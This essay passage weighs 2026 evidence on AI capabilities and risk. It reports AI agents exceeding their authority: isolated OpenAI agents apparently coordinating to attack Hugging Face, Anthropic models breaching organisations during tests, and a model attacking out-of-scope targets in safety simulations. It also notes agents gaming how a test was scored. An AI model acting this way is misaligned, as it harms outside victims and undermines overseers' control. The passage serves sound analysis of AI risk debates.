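### What the evidence of 2026 changes

AI capabilities have grown, and anyone can follow the published measurements. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later lowered its recent estimates by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

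Progress has been even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

Agents have also reached real systems without permission. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September The Next Web reported on simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute,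 which had switched off some safeguards on an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

This evidence does not depend on trusting executives who might profit from fear. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An outside group then examined what the agents had done.

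Some claims that talk of AGI can't be tested now look too broad. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that promises of AGI are nearly impossible to verify. That is still true of a promise to transform civilisation, but a forecast that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take a person a whole day can be checked. Bareis and colleagues describe the whole discussion as being about hypotheses that nobody can verify or falsify, but at least one of these, that AI systems might act together against their developers' instructions, now has a documented example. They also complain that it is unclear which indicators of danger to look for. Unauthorised access to outside systems is an obvious candidate, because companies, victims and governments can count the incidents.

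The risk that agents will coordinate and break into real systems is now plausible by Barnett and colleagues' own standard. But the Hugging Face case also partly supports their side. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how their test was scored. That resembles the gaming of tests, which Barnett and colleagues had already accepted as a real problem, and is very different from a plan to kill anyone.

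None of this establishes a risk of extinction. To kill everyone, AI would need goals that conflict with human survival, the ability to escape control for good and the physical means to kill billions of people, and every attempt to stop it would have to fail. In the incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their authority for a while, on computers, until people noticed and intervened. Nobody has passed Richards and colleagues' main checkpoint, a fully automated economy. High scores are also not the same as general ability. The same model scored 99.9% on the same puzzles on the same day with tools that OpenAI had designed, so the result depends heavily on the setup.

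The remaining dispute is about whether people will learn from their mistakes in time. Barnett and colleagues think so, because AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, and developers can find and fix problems at each one. They point out that this process made language models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI's repairs after the attack fit their account. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every repair so far has been to a system too weak to win, and that the methods must work the first time on a system that could win. The incidents can't settle this, since both sides expect weaker systems to have problems that people can fix.

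Evidence could still narrow the disagreement. If developers fix a fault in one generation of models and it doesn't come back in the next, more capable one, that favours Barnett and colleagues, whereas a fault that keeps returning in forms that are harder to detect favours Yudkowsky and Soares. Sociologists could help without giving up bracketing, by recording what each side predicts before the next generation arrives and whether anyone changes their mind afterwards.
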